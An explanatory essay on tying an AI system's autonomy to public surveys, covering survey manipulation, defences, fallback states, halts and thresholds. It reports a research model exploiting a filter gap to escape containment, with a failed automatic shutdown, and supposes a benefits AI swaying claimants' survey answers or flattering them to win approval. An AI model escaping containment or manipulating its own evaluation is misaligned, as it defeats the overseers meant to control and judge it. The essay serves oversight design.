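A benefits office might survey claimants to decide whether the AI that handles their claims should have more autonomy. Claimants may have little choice about talking to that AI, and when they ask why a payment is late, it might also explain what the coming survey is about. If the AI influences their answers this way, the office may not be able to tell from a high score whether it decides claims well or is just good at talking about them.

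Even a modest effect could change the result. In the benefits-office example, 71% of claimants supported letting the AI decide alone, but 75% was required. If every claimant talked to the AI a month before the survey, and this raised support by 10 points, with 40% of that effect lasting, support would reach 75% and the system would pass. None of these experiments tested how well an AI can argue for itself, so the figures are only illustrative.

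The trigger can be manipulated without anyone intending it. If the office trains its AI on satisfaction ratings, the training will favour whatever makes claimants approve of the AI, which may include flattery or playing down its mistakes. Approval also makes further approval easier to win, because an AI with more autonomy replaces more conversations with officials, and claimants then get more of their information about the office from the system they are judging.

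Forbidding the AI to discuss the survey or its own performance would stop it from telling claimants how often it makes mistakes. They have good reasons to ask, and the AI may be the quickest source of a correct answer. A better check is to have a random group of claimants deal only with officials for several months before the survey. If support is higher among those who talked to the AI, the office can ask both groups factual questions, such as how many refusals are overturned on appeal. If those who talked to the AI know no more than the others, that would suggest the AI persuaded them, although good service could also explain their higher support.

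### What the defences cost

| Defence | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from a full list | Reaching people who don't reply | Bribery of those selected, AI-written answers, persuasion |
| Identity checks | Privacy, and the loss of people without documents | Borrowed or bought identities, persuasion |
| Several independent measures | More data to collect, and more false failures | Anything that affects all the measures at once |
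| An independent measuring body | A protected budget and fair appointments | Pressure on the body itself |
| Unannounced timing | Less time for people to inform themselves | Influence that continues all year |

Random selection gives the most protection for the money. Fake accounts can flood an open comment page, but nobody can use them to volunteer for a sample that the office draws from its own records. Westwood thinks polls that sample from postal addresses are probably immune to his agent. The office should keep the names secret, because bribing or lobbying 1,000 known people is much cheaper than influencing a whole city. It should also follow up with people who don't answer, or the most motivated side will have too much weight. Random selection is difficult for a general-purpose chatbot because there is no complete list of the people it affects.

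An office that already knows its claimants can easily check identities by sending each claimant a single-use code. But a claimant who suspects that the office can see her answer may be afraid to say no, so one organisation should check identities and another should collect the answers. Claimants can also pass their codes to other people. The research described by the Association for Psychological Science found people buying and selling survey workers' accounts on Facebook.

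Tests that try to detect AI are a weaker substitute. *Equitable spam detection and prevention in a community-engaged public health survey* reports that fake respondents soon learned to get past the survey's screening question. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several tests that catch different things, and changing them often. In a binding vote, however, even their low error rate would exclude about 24 of every 1,000 real people, possibly including some who type unusually because of a disability. Anyone flagged should therefore get another way to answer, for example by telephone.

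An office could also compare the survey with other signs of support, such as how many claimants ask for a human official instead. Requiring a system to pass every measure makes fraud harder, but it also makes a good system more likely to fail. If each of three measures wrongly fails a good system 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the system will fail at least one of them 27% of the time. It seems better to base the decision on the survey and investigate when the other measures give a different result. The office must not control those measures either, since it could reduce requests for a human official by hiding the button.

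An independent body is the main defence against a slanted question, a convenient date or a self-serving choice of groups. This body, such as a national statistics office or an auditor, should set all three before anyone sees results. Survey companies have the skills but also an interest in the outcome. For example, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies as likely AI-written, and about 16% from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool. The finding may well be right, but a city would want someone with less at stake to check it.

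Keeping the survey date unannounced costs almost nothing. It stops an office from improving its service just for survey week, and it makes persuasion more expensive, because an effect that largely fades within a month has to be renewed all year. A single random date could still fall just after a scandal. Surveying 250 people on each of four random dates and pooling the answers would reduce that risk. The body could keep its briefing material permanently available, so that people can inform themselves without knowing the survey dates.

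## What state the system should fall back to

Even an honest survey establishes only that support is too low. The office still has to decide what happens to the AI the next morning. Under the benefits-office rule, the AI drops to the highest lower autonomy level that has enough support, but the office could choose other fallback states:

| Fallback state | Harm to people who depend on the system | Ease of reversal | Can people still do the work by hand? |
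|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | High, unless something else takes over | Easy at first, harder once the vendor has left | Only if the office kept trained staff |
| Return to an earlier version | Usually low, though habits and linked software may break | Easy if the office keeps both versions | They don't have to |
| Freeze at the present version | Low at first, rising as laws and security threats change | Easy | They don't have to |
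| Lower the autonomy level | Slower decisions | Easy | Partly, since they must check the AI's work |
| Restrict places or users | None for those still served, high for the rest | Easy | Only for the excluded cases |
| Hand over to people | Depends on how many people there are and how well they know the work | Easy technically, but the office has new staff to consider | Yes |

Switching the AI off takes one command, but handing its work over to people also requires trained staff with working forms and access to the files. The office has to pay for all of this during the years when the AI makes it look unnecessary.

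Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a week and has ten officials, each working 40 hours. Deciding a case from scratch takes two hours, and checking an AI draft takes 24 minutes, so the officials can decide 200 cases a week or check 1,000 drafts. If the AI can no longer decide alone and officials must sign off on its drafts, they can just keep up, but with no spare time they will be tempted to approve drafts unread. If the office switches the AI off, the queue grows by 800 cases a week and passes 20,000 within six months, which claimants who voted against letting the AI decide alone probably did not want.

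Freezing the current version makes sense when people object to a planned upgrade, but it doesn't help those who object to the version already running. A freeze also needs exceptions for security patches and changes in benefits law. Returning to an earlier version makes sense when support drops after an update.

Restricting the system works best when the objections are concentrated in one group. If claimants with disabilities reject the AI and others accept it, officials can take over those claimants' cases. The office could also send the AI only a share of all cases, as in the mixtures that Choo and colleagues studied.

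### Whether "off" is neutral

Switching a system off seems neutral because it removes something people did not agree to and adds nothing. Research on the side effects of AI gives reason to doubt this. Researchers in that field want an AI agent to do its task without changing much else, so they subtract a penalty from its reward. The penalty grows with the difference between the actual state of the world and a baseline, for which there are three common choices:

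- **Starting state:** the world as it was before the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would become if the agent did nothing from this step on.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of game-like environments for testing side effects, points out that the starting state is easy to use as a baseline but counts all natural change as a side effect. It would penalize a benefits AI for a recession that doubled the number of applicants. The inaction baseline avoids this, but it requires simulating a world without the agent, and it can reward the agent for undoing its own good work. In a standard example, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The agent can then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase is broken in the world where the agent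 never acted.

Stepwise inaction removes that incentive, since a rescued vase stays whole if the agent then does nothing. But *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that if an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The baseline is then a crash, so the agent is not penalized for damage that the crash would have caused anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define an equivalent for tasks in general.

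After five years of automated decisions, the three baselines differ widely for the benefits office too. In the starting state, the office had experienced caseworkers and a six-week queue. Nobody knows what it would look like now if it had never bought the AI, because it might have hired more people or bought something else. Under stepwise inaction, applications pile up from today. Switching the AI off produces only this last state, so it isn't a safe fallback.

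The same research includes a way to measure which states a change puts out of reach. In the measures that *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews, the reachability of a state is γ^*N*, where *N* is the fewest steps needed to reach it and γ is a number below 1. Relative reachability compares how reachable many possible states are from the current state and from the baseline, and counts the losses.

With γ = 0.9 per month, an office that kept its caseworkers and could return to human decisions in one month has a reachability of 0.9. If it dismissed them and needs a year to hire and train others, its reachability is 0.9^12, or 0.28. The dismissals therefore lower the reachability of this one outcome by 0.62, even if the AI's decisions were just as good. Most of the damage to the fallback happened when the office dismissed its staff, perhaps years before a survey went badly.

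A defender of "off" can reply that an office should not profit from dependence it created. If dismissing the caseworkers makes the AI impossible to remove, every office that wants to keep its AI will dismiss them. This is a good reason to make the office pay for a handover, but switching the AI off would still leave claimants stuck in the queue because of the office's decision. "Off" is close to neutral before a system's first deployment, or where people have good substitutes, and becomes less neutral as people come to rely on the system.

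### Two sudden withdrawals

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the block as a natural experiment. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. Their data cover Monday to Thursday in the weeks before and after the block began.

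Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of code people produced, but routine work declined. The chance that a user closed an issue, such as a reported bug, on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%. Users with newer accounts did better for a short time. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving less experienced programmers wrong answers they couldn't spot, but say it may just have distracted them.

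Other results from the same block look worse. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the productivity of users in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week. The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output roughly halved for two working days. The results vary too much with the choice of users and measures to support a precise estimate. The blocked tool was also only four months old, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, so a block today would probably disrupt more work.

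The evidence on circumvention is more consistent. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after the block, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. *Beyond Code* found that searches returned to their earlier level once the block ended. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid such tools on work devices, so people may have used them mostly at home. If a country restricts a chatbot after a failed vote, many users will probably keep using it through these tools. Benefit claimants can't do the same, but their caseworkers could start pasting files into a private chatbot, which would be worse than the system the claimants rejected.

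OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o shows that people can object to losing a model even when they get a newer one in exchange. On 7 August 2025 the company released GPT-5 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT. Users protested, and within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying subscribers. He later called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on in their work. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest and found that some people had built their work around the model and others had become attached to it as a companion. They were also angry about losing the choice. The posts came from people who cared enough to protest, so they don't show how common such feelings were.

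OpenAI could quickly reverse its earlier removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it still had the model. When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, but they are too small a share of users for any percentage threshold to detect.

Both the 2023 and 2025 withdrawals came with almost no warning. Withdrawal under an agreement condition rarely needs to be so sudden, because a survey takes weeks and low support is not in itself an emergency. The benefits office could give 60 days' notice, finish the cases in progress and bring in extra staff. If the survey uncovers a real danger, a separate safety rule should stop the system at once.

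### Stopping a car, or keeping it off the freeway

Engineers who automate driving have had to define a fallback state precisely. The standard SAE J3016 calls this a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3 of its automation scale, a person in the car must be ready to take over when the system signals. At levels 4 and 5, the system must reach the condition without help. The right manoeuvre depends on what has failed. A car with a flat tyre can pull onto the hard shoulder, but one whose sensors have failed may have to stop in its lane.

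A fallback can cause harm. In October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Because its software misjudged the collision, the taxi then started to pull over, which would normally have been the safer choice, and dragged her about 20 feet.

A state that is safe for one vehicle can be bad for a whole fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed and blocked the roads. Agreement conditions carry a similar risk because a failed survey affects every case at once. A benefits office may know from experience that officials can take over the occasional difficult application, without knowing whether they could take over every application at the same time.

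California's order against Waymo in November 2026 is a good example of a partial fallback. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway, and that another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* explains that the department modified Waymo's permit to exclude freeways instead of withdrawing it, and that Waymo then left freeways in its other markets too. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

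City service continued, so most riders could still take a taxi but lost a faster route. The restriction also matched the evidence, which concerned freeways. It stays in force until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo had already halted freeway rides once in 2026 and made corrections after similar incidents in May, but the corrections evidently had not solved the problem. A fallback rule should therefore require stronger evidence the second time.

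### Halting development

A developer can stop training a new model without taking anything away from the people who use its existing ones. The main effect is delay, and training can usually resume later from a saved copy.

In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller-scale training continued.

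The second, broader pause followed an incident on 20 September. While working on a research question, a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

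After a security incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing. It planned to start a fresh training run rather than continue training the model involved. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from later in October, describes offline training environments and tests in which its strongest models tried to break out of them.

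OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central halt system, which connects every job that runs a model on the research infrastructure and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

None of these decisions was based on a measurement of how many affected people objected. Regulators stopped ChatGPT in Italy and Waymo on California's freeways, while OpenAI paused its training over a safety failure and removed GPT-4o as a product decision. The cases are evidence about what happens once a system falls back, but little evidence about whether a survey is a good reason for it to do so.

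### Permission that expires

The failed shutdown in September shows a weakness of any rule under which a system stops only if someone acts. If the alarm, the software or the official fails, the system keeps running. The alternative is a permission that expires unless someone renews it.

*A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) proposes AI hardware that stops running unless its authorization is renewed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather begin with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Each industrial-scale AI machine would contain a secure chip that let it run only if it received signatures every week from three international bodies. All three would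 have to sign, so any one of them could cause the pause by not signing. The signatures would apply to every machine alike, so the signers could not quietly exempt a favoured company or country.

OpenAI's Control Room follows the same principle in one respect, because model output stops if the Control Room itself goes down.

The drawback is that ordinary failures also stop the system. If each of the three bodies signs on time in 99% of weeks, and their failures are unrelated, the chance of at least one accidental lapse in a year is 79%. Making each signature valid for four weeks while still renewing it weekly would nearly eliminate these accidents. But a body that wanted to stop the machines would then have to wait up to four weeks.

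Buterin's signers would not have to consult the public. A city could add that requirement by letting permission for the benefits AI expire after two years unless a new survey reaches the threshold. The director would then need a survey to keep the AI, even in a bad year, but opponents could end the deployment by cutting the survey's budget. Paying for the survey in advance would help prevent that. Returning to sign-off when permission expires would also help, because a missed deadline wouldn't leave claimants without decisions. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures rule out this kind of partial fallback.

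### Separate thresholds for losing and regaining autonomy

Suppose the benefits AI is drafting decisions for officials to sign off, which requires 60% support, and four surveys in a row show 61%, 59%, 62% and 58%. These differences are well within sampling error. A rule with a single threshold still changes the AI's autonomy three times. A rule that lowers autonomy only below 55% and restores it only above 65% never changes it:

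| Survey | Support | Single threshold of 60% | Lower below 55%, restore above 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | Sign-off | Sign-off |
| 2 | 59% | Suggesting | Sign-off |
| 3 | 62% | Sign-off | Sign-off |
| 4 | 58% | Suggesting | Sign-off |

Engineers call this hysteresis. A thermostat uses it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

If true support is exactly 60% and the office surveys 1,000 random claimants, each result is about equally likely to fall on either side of 60%. A single threshold at 60% would therefore change the AI's autonomy four or five times on average over ten surveys. Larger samples wouldn't prevent this, because the results would still fall on both sides. A result below 55% would occur by chance only about once in 1,600 surveys of this size.

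One drawback of using two thresholds is that the outcome depends on past support. Two cities with the same software and 60% support could give the AI different levels of autonomy, because support had fallen from 70% in one and risen from 50% in the other. The system can also take a long time to respond to a real decline. If true support drops to 57%, each survey has only a 10% chance of showing less than 55%. With a survey every six months, the AI would keep its autonomy for about five more years on average. A new system should therefore have to reach the upper threshold before it starts, so that the office gives the AI the benefit of the doubt only after support has been that high.

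The right thresholds, and the gap between them, depend on the sample size and the stakes. In a group of 50 respondents with 60% true support, about one survey in four would fall below 55% by chance, so a ten-point gap gives little protection against chance results when the rule requires minimum support within small groups. For a system that could do serious harm, the office could raise both thresholds, for example by reducing the system's autonomy when support falls below 65% and restoring it when support rises above 75%.

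### When people see the trigger coming

Two thresholds deal with random variation, but they can't stop people from acting on what they expect the rule to do. This proved costly in China's stock market in January 2016. A new circuit breaker took effect on the 4th. It would stop trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the index moved by 7%.

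The index hit both limits on the first day, reaching the second only about seven minutes after trading resumed from the 15-minute halt. It hit both again on 7 January, and the session lasted about half an hour, including the halt. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

Investors who feared being unable to sell later probably sold at once, which pushed the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, models it. In their model, a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the limit and makes reaching the limit more likely. The seven minutes are hard to explain without the rule, even though the Chinese episode is not a clean test. Investors were also worried about a falling currency and weak manufacturing, and on 11 January Shanghai's main index lost more than 5% with no circuit breaker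 in force.

American circuit breakers pause trading when the market falls 7% or 13% and close it at 20%. In March 2020 the first limit stopped trading on four days, and the market never reached the second. The wide gap between these two limits may have helped, because investors who resumed trading after a 7% fall were still far from the next halt.

Something similar could happen to an AI system whose support is falling toward 55%. The vendor may stop fixing software it expects to lose, and officials who foresee a heavier workload may look for other jobs. Both would make the service worse and lower support further. Opponents will also campaign hardest when a few more no votes would push support below the threshold. But a deployer close to the threshold also has a strong reason to improve the service, so support could rise or fall, and there is no evidence yet from an AI deployment. A mild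 first step seems the safest design. If falling below 55% only moves the AI from sign-off to suggesting, with 60 days' notice, people have much less to gain by acting early than if it ends the vendor's contract.

### Acting only where wishes agree

Every fallback so far applies to a whole system or to a place where it operates. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, instead considers agreement on each matter separately. It proposes a goal for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere".

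Yudkowsky wanted agreement to depend on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not just on how many people hold them. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also wanted agreement to be easier to block than to establish, and he required more of it the more narrowly the AI would steer the future. The benefits office's thresholds similarly rise with the amount of autonomy.

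Where people's extrapolated wishes conflicted, the AI would not act on them and would leave the matter to people. If those wishes agreed that the AI should not carry them out at all, it would replace itself with something people preferred or shut down in an orderly way.

Nobody knows how to calculate such wishes, and Yudkowsky soon considered the essay obsolete. Its proposal also has the baseline problem in an extreme form. If people's wishes conflict over compulsory vaccination, an AI that could stop an epidemic would do nothing while the disease spread. Leaving a matter to people is a reasonable fallback only if they can still deal with it.
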